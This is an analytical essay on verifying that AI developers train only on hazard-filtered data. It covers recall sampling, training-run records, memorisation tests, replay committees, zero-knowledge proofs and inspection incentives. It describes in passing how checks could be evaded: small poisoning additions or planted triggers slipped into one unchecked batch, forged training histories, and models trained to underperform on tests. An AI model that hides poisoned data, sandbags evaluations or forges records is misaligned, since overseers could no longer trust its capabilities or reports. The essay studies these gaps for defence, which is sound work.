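Many documents, such as recipes and football reports, take seconds to dismiss and do not need a virologist. General readers or a language model could go through the sample first and send doubtful cases to specialists. But if the first reader wrongly rejected 34% of the hazardous documents, as the legal reviewers did with relevant ones, the specialists would not see them. A language model would be another classifier, and would miss some kinds of hazardous document itself. The specialists should therefore read a random share of the documents the first reader rejected, and the inspector should use what they find to correct the estimate.

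Retained and discarded samples need different safeguards. A simple random sample of retained documents is almost entirely harmless, so its readers need to be trustworthy with trade secrets and personal information more than with dangerous biology. Readers need clearance for both kinds of material if the sample includes discarded documents or is weighted towards high hazard scores. Researchers already have to apply before they can download the biology set that O'Brien and colleagues used, which comes from the collection of papers behind the WMDP questions. The inspector could keep a similar list of approved readers and let them work only on the developer's premises.

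In the ordinary legal test, the party that produced the documents reads the sample itself. An opponent who distrusts the result can go to court, but a rival state may have no court to turn to. A panel of experts from the developer, the inspector's office and at least one other party to the agreement would be more credible.

The confirmed finds need the strictest protection, even if there are only one or two. Each is a hazardous document known to get past the agreed filter, and anyone who saw it could look for similar text or write some. The developer should remove these documents from the corpus and search for similar ones. The panel can publish the number of finds and the recall interval, and give the documents only to the people who maintain the classifier.

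## Linking the screened corpus to the trained model

A developer with perfect screening records could still train on different files, or add the scanned journals it never entered in the inventory. Nobody can extract a list of training documents from a finished model's weights, so the inspector needs evidence from the training run.

### From retained documents to training batches

Training updates a model's weights many times, computing each update from one batch of text. The inspector has to establish that every batch contained only documents the filter retained, and that updates on those batches alone turned the starting weights into the final ones.

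Checking the batches mostly requires record-keeping. Training programs usually join documents end to end and cut them into sequences of equal length, so a batch's fingerprint will not match any document's. The developer would therefore commit to the program that joins and cuts the documents, and to a fingerprint for every batch. The inspector could draw batches at random, have the developer show which documents each one contains, and look those up in the committed list of retained documents. As with re-runs of the filter, if 3,000 sampled batches all passed, the inspector would have 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the listed batches contain text from outside the retained documents.

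It is much harder to show that the developer trained on the listed batches and no others.

### Replaying parts of a run

The earliest method, proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. It let a developer support a claim to own a model by showing a training history that could have produced the weights. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, and records the data used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed using the same method to show that a developer had trained on an approved collection and had not first trained on privately scraped data, which is close to what the inspector needs to verify.

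The verifier replays segments of the training run because a fresh run would prove nothing. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that two honest runs from different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models. A few updates from a saved checkpoint, however, give almost the same result each time, differing only by rounding.

Later researchers found ways to forge these histories with less computation than training takes, partly because the checks tolerate rounding differences. Su and colleagues tested a version of proof-of-learning that measures the distance between the claimed and replayed weights. In attacks on a language model with 4 billion parameters, it blocked every attempt when the developer saved a checkpoint after each update, but none when there were 2,000 updates between checkpoints.

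Replay also takes a lot of compute. The chance of catching a false segment follows the same formula as for re-running the filter, but replaying a segment takes as much compute as training on it did, far more than scoring a document. If the developer added text to just one of 1,000 segments, the inspector would have to replay 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take nearly as much compute as retraining the model.

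### Memorisation tests

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) sought to verify the training data itself, even if the developer was willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the original training run. They called this goal "proof of training data".

Choi and colleagues first made a false training history harder to invent by deriving the run's random choices from its data. The developer hashes the fingerprints of all the documents together with a number of its choice, and the result determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Under a filter agreement, the developer could use the fingerprints of the retained documents. Changing one comma in the corpus would give different starting weights and an unrelated order. A developer that had secretly trained on another corpus would have to find a training run that used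 the retained documents, in an order it could not choose, and ended at the weights it already had. Choi and colleagues argue that finding such a run is impractical, though they have no complete proof.

Their second tool relies on the fact that a model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. For a given checkpoint, they define:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

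Memorisation of a document is the model's average loss on unseen text minus its loss on the document, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a memorisation of 0.2. If the training record is accurate, memorisation jumps at the checkpoint immediately after the document's segment, then fades. An inspector can use this pattern to test whether each checkpoint followed training on the data listed for it. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes only about 1.3% as much computing as the training run, because the inspector runs the model without updating it.

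The tests detected several forgeries of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. When the researchers joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the second half showed no trace of the earlier data. Checkpoints made by averaging other checkpoints showed no memorisation of the segments they supposedly followed. The tests could also detect when a developer had skipped some of the listed data.

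Added data is harder to detect, because the inspector can measure memorisation only for documents they have, and a developer that adds hazardous text will not hand it over. Replaying the segment that contains the addition can reveal it. A large addition also makes the weights move unusually far, so the inspector can tell which segment to replay. In the experiment, Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5% of one segment and could see the jump in weight movement. But a segment held about 490 million tokens, so the addition was about 25 million tokens. In the poisoning experiments, 250 documents were enough. At the average document length in *Deep Ignorance*, that would be about 300,000 tokens, or 0.06% of a segment.

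Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data, including planted triggers. A developer could hide a larger addition by leaving out an equal amount of listed data, so that the weights move a normal distance, or perhaps by secretly making smaller adjustments for a while. The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its data, code and checkpoints.

### A record of every update

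In *Training Witnesses*, Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma deal with the problem of where to look by recording every update and choosing some for replay as training proceeds. A small recording program runs beside the training program on the developer's own machines. The procedure is as follows:

1. At the start, the recorder stores hashes of the starting weights and of the program that performs an update, with a number valid for only one run.
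2. Before each update, it takes fingerprints of the weights, the batch and the optimiser state, which is the set of running totals that the training program uses to size its adjustments.
3. After the update, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
4. It computes a random-looking number from the record so far, which determines whether to check this update. The developer cannot learn the number before committing to the result.
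5. If the update is due for a check, the recorder runs the declared program again on the same inputs and compares the results.
6. It signs the record, includes a hash of the previous one and discards the signing key, so that nobody can later rewrite part of the chain.

The inspector checks that each update in the finished chain began with the weights that the previous one produced. The inspector also takes the finished model's fingerprint and looks for it in the chain. The inspector does not need a training cluster for these checks, because the developer's processors have already done the replays.

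An ordinary hash would be slow to compute on billions of weights after every update, and the smallest rounding difference would change it. Liu and Sharma instead compute a fingerprint by adding up the weights in fixed random proportions. Suppose a model had two weights, 1 and 2, and the fingerprint was 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, or 2.2. A cheat could keep the total at 2.2 only by changing both weights, for instance by raising the first by 0.4 and lowering the second by 0.3. With many such totals, a change has to alter many weights at once to leave them all the same. When the researchers searched for harmful changes that would leave the fingerprint intact, it still exposed every change that made a meaningful difference to the model's output.

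They tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, checking 1% of updates. Training the largest model, on two processors, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without the system. If the same overhead applied to one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*, it would add about 3,000 GPU-hours, roughly as many as the filtering took. Nobody has shown that the overhead stays the same on thousands of processors.

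### Additions that escape a 1% check

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of additions large enough to poison a model, but they spread the added text evenly through training. Detection depends more on the number of false updates than on the number of documents. If 1% of updates are checked, the probability that n false updates all escape is 0.99^n. If a developer added 250 documents in 250 separate updates, the recorder would detect at least one about 92% of the time.

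But one batch of the size that Choi and colleagues used could hold about 400 average documents. A developer could put all 250 documents in a single update and avoid detection 99% of the time. One update would probably teach the model little, but even if the developer repeated the batch ten times, the chance of avoiding detection would be about 90%. Checking 10% of updates would reduce that chance to 35%, but replays would require nearly a tenth more computing. Parties worried about small additions should therefore base the checking rate on the fewest updates in which a model could learn something dangerous, which nobody has measured.

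### What the inspector has to trust

The recorder runs on hardware that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it, because they have obscured its code and the keys inside. They asked an AI agent to forge a valid record for a model with undeclared training data, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a full security audit, and a state intelligence service would have far more time. Their mathematical proofs assume a stronger arrangement, in which the recorder produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, but they measured overheads on the faster version with obscured code. Secure hardware might eventually be a better place for the recorder.

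The inspector should check the starting weights as carefully as the updates. If a developer secretly trained on an unfiltered corpus and started the record afterwards, the chain would still be valid. The method allows starting weights that have already been trained because people also use it for fine-tuning, which starts from an existing model. A filter agreement should therefore require random starting weights that the inspector can regenerate, as in the scheme by Choi and colleagues. A developer could also hide training text in the code of an update program, so the recorder measures the program's size.

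Under the security argument, an abandoned run counts as a failed verification, so that a developer cannot keep restarting until the random checks miss the data it added. But large training runs often crash, so the agreement would also have to specify how a developer resumes from the last recorded update.

### Was a discarded document used?

The recorder also fingerprints every short run of consecutive tokens in each batch. The inspector can use these fingerprints to check whether a particular document was in the training data without reading the rest. A search that confirms a document's absence is called an exclusion query.

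If the filter had correctly discarded the review article about a dangerous virus (score 0.93), the inspector would get the article from the sealed set and convert it into tokens with the model's tokenizer. If the recorder used windows of 50 tokens, a 6,000-token article would have 5,951 overlapping windows. The inspector would compute a fingerprint for each window and search the chain for it.

- If none matches, no recorded batch contained any 50-token stretch of the article.
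- If a few neighbouring windows match, a retained document probably quotes the article or shares a standard passage with it.
- If nearly all match, the developer trained on the article. A cut between two sequences would remove at most 49 windows, so the inspector should expect at least 5,902 matches even if the program split the article once.

A full match is strong evidence of a breach unless the developer had declared the use, for instance as suppression. The inspector can also run the query on a random sample of the discarded documents. If a sample of 3,000 yields no matches, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the discarded documents were in the recorded batches.

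The search finds only text copied verbatim. If the developer changed one token in every 50, no window would match. Shorter windows would catch more altered copies but would also match common phrases. An exclusion query covers only the batches recorded in the chain. If the developer trained on an article without recording it, the inspector would have to rely on the replays to detect it.

Liu and Sharma describe what a verifier can check under different degrees of openness:

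| What the developer discloses | Confirm the declared training data | Confirm that a given document is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and finished weights | Yes | Yes |
| Finished weights only | No | Yes |
| Access to the model through a service | No | No |

The second row suits an inspector who may examine the weights but not the corpus. However, the paper is unclear about whether open weights are enough for this check. It lists the absence check as available with open weights, but elsewhere describes exclusion queries as a defence against a type of attack that it says it can stop only when the training data is also open. The parties should test the query on documents they have planted before relying on it.

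Anyone with the chain could search it for any passage they already have, so a publisher could look for its own books. A developer worried about copyright would probably want only the inspector to hold it.

### Replay by a committee

In OVIG, the system by Su and colleagues for checking outsourced fine-tuning, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals of the run. The committee compares gradients rather than weights because later steps in an update can shrink the effect of tampering on the weights.

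For a run of one million updates, OVIG added 14.3% to the total computation when a committee of five audited 5% of the intervals. Saving checkpoints only every 2,000 updates reduced the stored evidence from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. In the intervals they checked, OVIG detected all the tampering the researchers tried, including changes to the training data. It assumes that a majority of the committee is honest but, unlike the recorder in *Training Witnesses*, does not depend on a protected program on the developer's machines.

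The system would be harder to use on a secret corpus because the committee needs the data, settings and checkpoints, and there is no privacy during a dispute. The cost figures come from training about 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, which is far from pretraining. An audit of 5% of the intervals would also have a 95% chance of missing an addition confined to one interval. To compensate, the system makes the trainer forfeit a deposit if caught, but this might not deter a state that wanted the capability badly enough.

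### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Akgül and colleagues describe a zero-knowledge proof that a developer fine-tuned a small add-on to a model using the declared updates on committed data. The proof fails if the developer swaps in an example the data policy does not allow, or skips or reorders updates. Balan and colleagues note that many proofs of this kind require the training procedure to be public. Developers often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

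Proving a full pretraining run still takes too long to be practical. *zkDL* (2023) introduced proofs of training for neural networks and covers models with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA, a later system for fine-tuning add-ons, handles a model with 13 billion parameters but takes about 250 seconds to prove one update. At that rate, 100,000 updates would take one machine 290 days, and pretraining changes all the weights, not just an add-on.

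*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes making proofs practical by checking only a random sample of the calculations. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and procedure, then publishes hashes of intermediate results throughout the run. Devices on the network cables record fingerprints of the traffic between machines. These fingerprints give the inspector evidence from outside the developer's records, so the developer cannot simply invent a run. The design keeps the architecture secret and checks the arithmetic that the processors performed.

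The design could also cover the filter. Before training, the developer would state that a public classifier flags no more than a certain share of the corpus, then prove the classifier's outputs on a random sample of committed documents. The paper suggests estimating the share in the whole corpus with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, but this is a poor choice when flagged documents are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1% would require about 1.5 million documents, even if the classifier flagged none of them. The rule of three would require only 3,000. Each proof takes several minutes, so this difference would decide whether the check was practical.

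Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2–10% overhead for the developer and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system yet, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that gradients were calculated correctly for a model of even one million parameters. They write that nobody has done this, presumably meaning in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, since zkDL handles larger models by converting the numbers from floating point.

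| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | What the verifier must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters for the memorisation effect; 124 million for forgeries | About 1.3% of training, plus any replays | Data, code and checkpoints |
| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Starting and finished weights, and the chain |
| OVIG | 4 billion, of which 25 million trained in the cost test | 14.3% more computing | Data, settings and checkpoints for the intervals checked |
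| VeriLoRA | 13 billion, training only an add-on | 250 seconds per update | Commitments and the proof |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | None | 2–10%, estimated | Commitments, network fingerprints and proofs |

The chained record looks the most practical for a pretraining run today, provided the inspector can trust the recorder. It reveals less than a full replay and requires far less computation than existing proofs. The parties could add network devices, which *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends as the default way to capture evidence.

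All these methods cover only the training run that the developer presents. The inspector should confirm that the model in public use has the same weights as the final model in the record, and ask for a further record of any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. These methods do not detect a second, secret run, but *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checks on whether a data centre is doing undeclared training.

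### Model tests as supporting evidence

Testing the finished model is an easy cross-check, though a high score is more informative than a low one. The inspector needs a reference score from models trained on data known to have passed the same filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored about 24% to 27% on the completion test, and the unfiltered model scored 36%. On a test of 1,000 such questions, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a score of 36% would need an explanation but 27% would not.

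Undeclared data is only one possible explanation. The filter may have missed more than the parties thought, the test questions may have leaked into the corpus, or the developer may have added the knowledge in a later stage of training. A more capable model may also work out answers from the general biology it was allowed to learn, so the reference models need to be similarly capable.

An invented example shows why a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer trained on undeclared hazardous text. A developer that did so gets a high score only half the time, because it may also have suppressed the model's hazardous knowledge, while an honest developer gets one 5% of the time. A high score would raise the inspector's estimate from 10% to 53%, while a low score would lower it only to about 5.5%.

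A low score is even weaker evidence because a model can be trained to underperform deliberately. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call designing tests that work on such models a very difficult open problem. General benchmarks help even less. Su and colleagues tampered with training to change ten chosen predictions in each of two models. All the changes succeeded, but overall top-1 accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

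The inspector can also use a high score to decide where to look next. If a model does unexpectedly well on questions about one family of viruses, the inspector can pick out discarded documents that contain the answers and run exclusion queries on them. If the queries find nothing, specialists can search the retained documents for the same facts in other words. If the specialists also find nothing, the inspector has good reason to replay more of the run and ask for the records of later training.

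## Incentives to weaken the filter

Most of the checks described so far compare a developer's conduct with the agreed filter. They do little about a developer that argues for a more lenient filter, either in the first negotiations or at each update. How hard it argues will depend on how much it would lose under a strict filter.

### What a strict filter costs

Filtering hardly changed general test scores in *Deep Ignorance*, so most of the lost performance is in subjects close to the hazard. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, and they chose between their candidate filters on that basis. A broad filter can also affect the general public. When Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens, their largest model's answers to common health questions scored about ten times lower for correctness. They had deliberately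 targeted medicine, but the result shows what users would lose if an agreement defined its hazard that broadly.

Drug companies and laboratories would be the first to notice the knowledge that a filtered model lacks. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted customers, but Anthropic says this would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model, and calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

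Filtering also takes time. The run is short (a day and a half in *Deep Ignorance*), but a developer might wait months for the parties to approve a new version of the filter, or have to screen old data again after a fault. The developer also has to train two models, one with the filter and one without, to find out how the filter affects a model's abilities. Stella Biderman told Fortune that the expense and time keep most academic and nonprofit groups from doing this kind of research. Large companies can afford it, though a three-month launch delay may cost them more than the computing.

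All these drawbacks are worse for a developer whose rivals filter less. If every developer filters equally strictly, none loses customers to another because of the filter. But equal filtering also increases the reward for cheating, because a lone cheater would have the only strong biology model on the market.

### Do large models benefit from the removed text?

Filtering also leaves a developer with less text to train on. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need filtering at all. They studied quality filters, which try to remove spam, repetition and other poor text, not hazard filters. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often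 repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five, once they had trained long enough. The larger models even learned something from extra documents whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared near each other.

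The advantage requires a great deal of computing. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the whole collection of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on one standard filtered version at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate of the computing used in the largest training runs, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They expect filtering to remain important for developers short of computing power.

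This is weak evidence that a hazard filter leaves a model short of training text. Even the loosest of the quality filters removed about half of the sample, while the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues made up the difference by training on slightly more than one pass through the retained documents, and Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which repetition brought diminishing returns only after about four passes.

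The study suggests that a large model would learn from hazardous documents if trained on them. Mohri and colleagues expect lasting harm to a model only from text that teaches falsehoods, such as a claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France. A paper on a dangerous virus is mostly accurate, so removing it deprives the model of real knowledge, as the filter is meant to do.

Looser quality filters would also increase the amount of text that the hazard filter has to screen. The standard filtered version kept 13% of the tokens, so a developer that stopped using that quality filter would have to screen nearly eight times as much text. Most of the added text would be messy web pages, and nobody knows the published word list's recall on those.

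### The dispute between Wei and O'Brien

Developers will accept these drawbacks more readily if filtering makes their models much safer, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic (and is not the Wei who led the Evo 2 study), explained on X in 2026 why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering has one great advantage, which is that a developer need not worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if the model has no knowledge of the dangerous subject.

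Wei gave two main reasons for the decision. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in those areas. He expected this problem to grow as models use tools to do their own research, and said that also filtering data of that kind had not given enough assurance. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he thought making it work would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry. Anthropic was not sure that the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to science. It preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Wei left open whether filtering might suit other subjects, such as research on controlling AI systems.

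Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before changing his mind. Wei had not said how the loss of dangerous knowledge compared with the loss of related harmless knowledge, whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks. O'Brien also asked whether the company had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In his own project, replacing the removed documents with extra general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

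Part of the disagreement may be over how to describe similar results. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported a 33% reduction the year before, a fall of 2.9 percentage points. Wei could reasonably have called an effect of that size small, although he did not say which experiments he meant.

The two men also had different models in mind. Anthropic keeps its weights private and can screen every conversation, so filtering has to add something to its existing safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights loses control of any safeguard that runs outside the model. O'Brien made this point in his reply, but he has since moved somewhat towards Wei's view of tools. He now fears that his paper gave "a too rosy picture of data filtering".

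*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports that as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on removed subjects and stayed small on everything else. This supports O'Brien, but the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, which is weak evidence of how useful they would be in a laboratory.

Evidence from gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion parameters, suggests instead that filtering has little effect. Because the model's biology scores stayed on trend, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". However, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by only about half, which is a mild intervention because a model can learn most facts from the remaining half. OpenAI also used a weapons filter it had built earlier for GPT-4o. If the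 data for o4-mini, the comparison model, went through the same filter, the experiment tested only the effect of the halving.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is far larger, in what the company calls the 3-trillion-parameter class. Removing data on cyberattacks lowered its score on Moonshot's own hacking test, but AsiaOne reports that the model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot had also removed such material from its reinforcement learning, so the pretraining filter may account for only part of the drop. Nobody has published a matched comparison on hazardous biology at this scale, and an agreement could usefully require one.

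### Weakening a filter within the rules

A developer that doubts the filter's benefit and bears the burden of filtering will prefer a weaker filter. If the agreement gives it enough discretion, it can weaken the filter without breaking any rule.

| How the filter becomes weaker | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The definition of hazard is narrow | Independent experts label sample documents before the parties adopt the definition |
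| The threshold is lenient | A minimum recall, measured on the developer's real corpus |
| The test set is flattering | An outside examiner draws the documents and keeps them secret until the test |
| Updates are slow | Scheduled reviews, with a default rule if the parties miss the deadline |

A narrow definition can still make an effective filter. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 650 million parameters on data filtered under several definitions. Excluding only viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the database entries, while excluding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%. The wider exclusion removed 42 times as many entries but did only about 1.6 times as much damage to the model's predictions for viral proteins. A party that proposes a narrower definition may therefore have a good case, but it should have to support it with matched models like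 these. Independent labels would show which documents the change would let into the training data.

Parties can also bargain less openly over the filter's threshold, because that one number controls both safety and usefulness. Chen and colleagues describe tuning it to suit their requirements, and O'Brien and colleagues set theirs by how much data they were willing to lose. Under an agreement, the parties should instead set a minimum recall first, then let the developer use any threshold that meets it on the real corpus. If a poor classifier means discarding a lot of harmless text to reach that minimum, the developer has a reason to pay for a better one.

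A test set can accidentally overstate performance, as Anthropic's synthetic documents did. The risk is greater when the developer stands to gain from a good result. Moonshot chose the data to remove, wrote the test and reported the score. It may have done all three honestly, but readers cannot tell what score a different test would have given.

A developer benefits from slow updates whenever the current filter has a known gap. Delay is hard to punish because a request for another study or another month of comments is usually reasonable in itself. A default rule removes the incentive to delay: if the parties have not decided by the review date, the inspector's proposed correction applies until they do. Developers should also have to report any gap within a fixed time of discovering it, so that they don't gain by keeping quiet until the next review.

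### A simple inspection game

Suppose that a weaker filter would earn a developer 20 million dollars, mostly from laboratories that want a better biology model. If the developer cares only about money, weakening the filter pays when:

gain > detection probability × penalty

If weakening the filter gains a developer 20 million dollars and the penalty is 100 million, the break-even chance of detection is 20%. Weakening is profitable at a 15% chance, where the expected penalty is 15 million, but not at 25%, where it is 25 million.

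The inspector also chooses whether to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs $2 million and detects half of all weakened filters, and each detection is worth $40 million to the other parties. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance that the developer has weakened its filter is above 10%, since 10% × 50% × $40 million is $2 million. An inspector free to decide case by case will inspect less when violations seem rarer than that, and developers will then weaken their filters more often. In the standard solution of such games, the violation rate settles at 10%. Raising the penalty for violations does not lower this rate, because the penalty does not affect whether an inspection is worthwhile to the inspector. Instead, the inspector inspects less often.

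The parties can avoid this by fixing the inspection rate in the agreement. With the same numbers, examining more than 40% of training runs would raise the chance of detection above 20%, and weakening the filter would no longer be worthwhile.

### Honest misses and the limits of penalties

The game assumes that an inspector can identify whatever they detect. This is nearly true of a compliance failure, which re-running the filter can confirm, but low recall is harder to interpret.

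In the earlier test, experts read 10,000 retained documents, and the filter passes if they find no more than two hazardous ones. A filter with 98% recall fails about 7% of the time, and one with 90% recall fails about 88% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 developers deliberately lowered their recall from 98% to 90%, about 88 of them would fail, along with about 63 of the 900 honest developers. If every failure brought a fine, honest developers would receive about four in ten of the fines.

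In this example, weakening the filter raises the chance of a fine by 81 percentage points, so a fine of 25 million dollars would just outweigh a gain of 20 million. But honest developers sometimes fail by chance, so the fine would also cost them an average of 1.75 million dollars per inspection. Fining only developers who fail two independent samples would greatly reduce that cost. An honest filter fails both about 0.5% of the time and a weakened one about 77%, so a fine of 26 million dollars would still outweigh the gain, and would cost an honest developer about 130,000 dollars per inspection on average.

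However, a second sample corrects only for bad luck in sampling. A developer may have added millions of forum posts since the last test without knowing that the filter's recall has fallen to 90%. The experts would find the same kinds of document at the same rate if the developer had lowered recall deliberately. Only evidence of what the developer knew, such as an internal test that it never submitted, could distinguish the two cases. If the inspector found such evidence for one deliberate violation in ten, the fine would have to rise to about 260 million dollars to deter deliberate violations. Few developers would sign an agreement that exposed them to a mistaken fine of that size.

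It seems better to separate the remedy from the punishment. Whatever the cause of low recall, the developer would have to adopt a better filter, screen its data again and withhold the model until it had dealt with the missed text. If the remedy cancelled the whole gain whenever a filter failed both samples, the expected gain from weakening the filter would fall from 20 million dollars to about 4.5 million, and a fine of 6 million would be enough to deter it. The large penalties could then be kept for concealed test results and deliberate compliance failures. This would still be hard on an honest developer whose model has finished training, since the only full remedy may be to retrain it.

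### Pressure to remove too much

Some parties will want a filter that is too strict. A regulator can expect blame if a model helps someone cause an epidemic, but little blame if an overly strict filter keeps a vaccine from being developed. A company without customers in the life sciences loses little from a broad definition of hazard, and may welcome one that handicaps a rival.

Politicians may also find a broad filter appealing because it sounds simple. The British MP Sarah Edwards, quoted in the discussion under O'Brien's post, told a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 that she was unclear "why we need to train them on everything in the world entirely". That is a fair question about a model that does one narrow job in a public office, but for a general model used in research, it is difficult to know in advance which parts of biology its users will need.

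The protein models illustrate the harm that over-filtering can do. The wider exclusions that Maiwald and colleagues tested covered phages, viruses that infect bacteria and that doctors are studying as a treatment for resistant infections. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, the damage stayed largely within those groups, so an agreement aimed at human disease could leave phages in the data and still largely serve its purpose. The harm did not spread far beyond viruses either, and in the larger models one kind of prediction for non-viral proteins improved slightly. For language models the boundaries are less clear, and Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

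A recall floor on its own encourages over-filtering, because a developer can always meet it by discarding more. The agreement should also limit the damage to harmless subjects, either by setting a minimum precision for the discarded documents or by setting a maximum drop in scores on tests of ordinary biology and chemistry. Researchers outside the companies should be able to challenge the removal of a whole topic. The review that considers adding terms to the word list should also consider deleting old ones.

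### Who should build the classifier

Whoever builds the classifier can tilt it towards leniency or strictness, often without meaning to.

| Builder | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | They know their own data and can work quickly | They gain from leniency |
| Governments | They have cleared specialists and secret threat assessments | They gain from strictness, and rivals may distrust them |
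| Joint team | Each side can check the others' choices | Disagreement may delay it, and somebody has to pay |

Developers already build their own filters, and reusing them from one model to the next, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, presumably saves a lot of work. But outsiders learn little about these filters.

Governments have more experience testing finished models than building filters. According to NIST, the US standards agency, its AI centre, CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Because the two institutes used the same test for several developers' models, their result is easier to interpret than a score on Moonshot's own test. They could provide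 a similar service for filters, but Chinese developers might hesitate to install a classifier built in Washington or London, and American and British developers are at least as likely to hesitate over one built in China.

*Deep Ignorance* is the best example of joint work, since researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford built its filter together and published the code. The AI Security Institute also worked with university researchers and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio on the protein models. Neither team had to screen a commercial corpus or satisfy rival companies, so a filter for an agreement would be harder to build.

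The filter needs subject knowledge, whoever is in charge of it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested two general-purpose safety classifiers on requests about dangerous biology. ShieldGemma-9B caught only 50.9% of them, while Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 84.5% but also blocked 11.3% of harmless requests. Neither could reliably tell the design of a toxin from ordinary protein engineering, and the paper concludes that making a classifier larger does not help unless it has learned the relevant biology. Chatbot requests are much shorter than training documents, so these classifiers might do better or worse as filters, but the parties should not assume that a general safety classifier will be adequate.

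A joint team could divide the work so that nobody evaluates their own work. Developers would supply engineers and samples of real data, since they know which formats cause trouble. Specialists from several governments and universities would write the definition and label the documents. The inspector would hold the secret test set and take no part in building the classifier. Developers could share the cost in proportion to their spending on training, so that a small company would not have to choose between paying for its own expensive filter and using a rival's.
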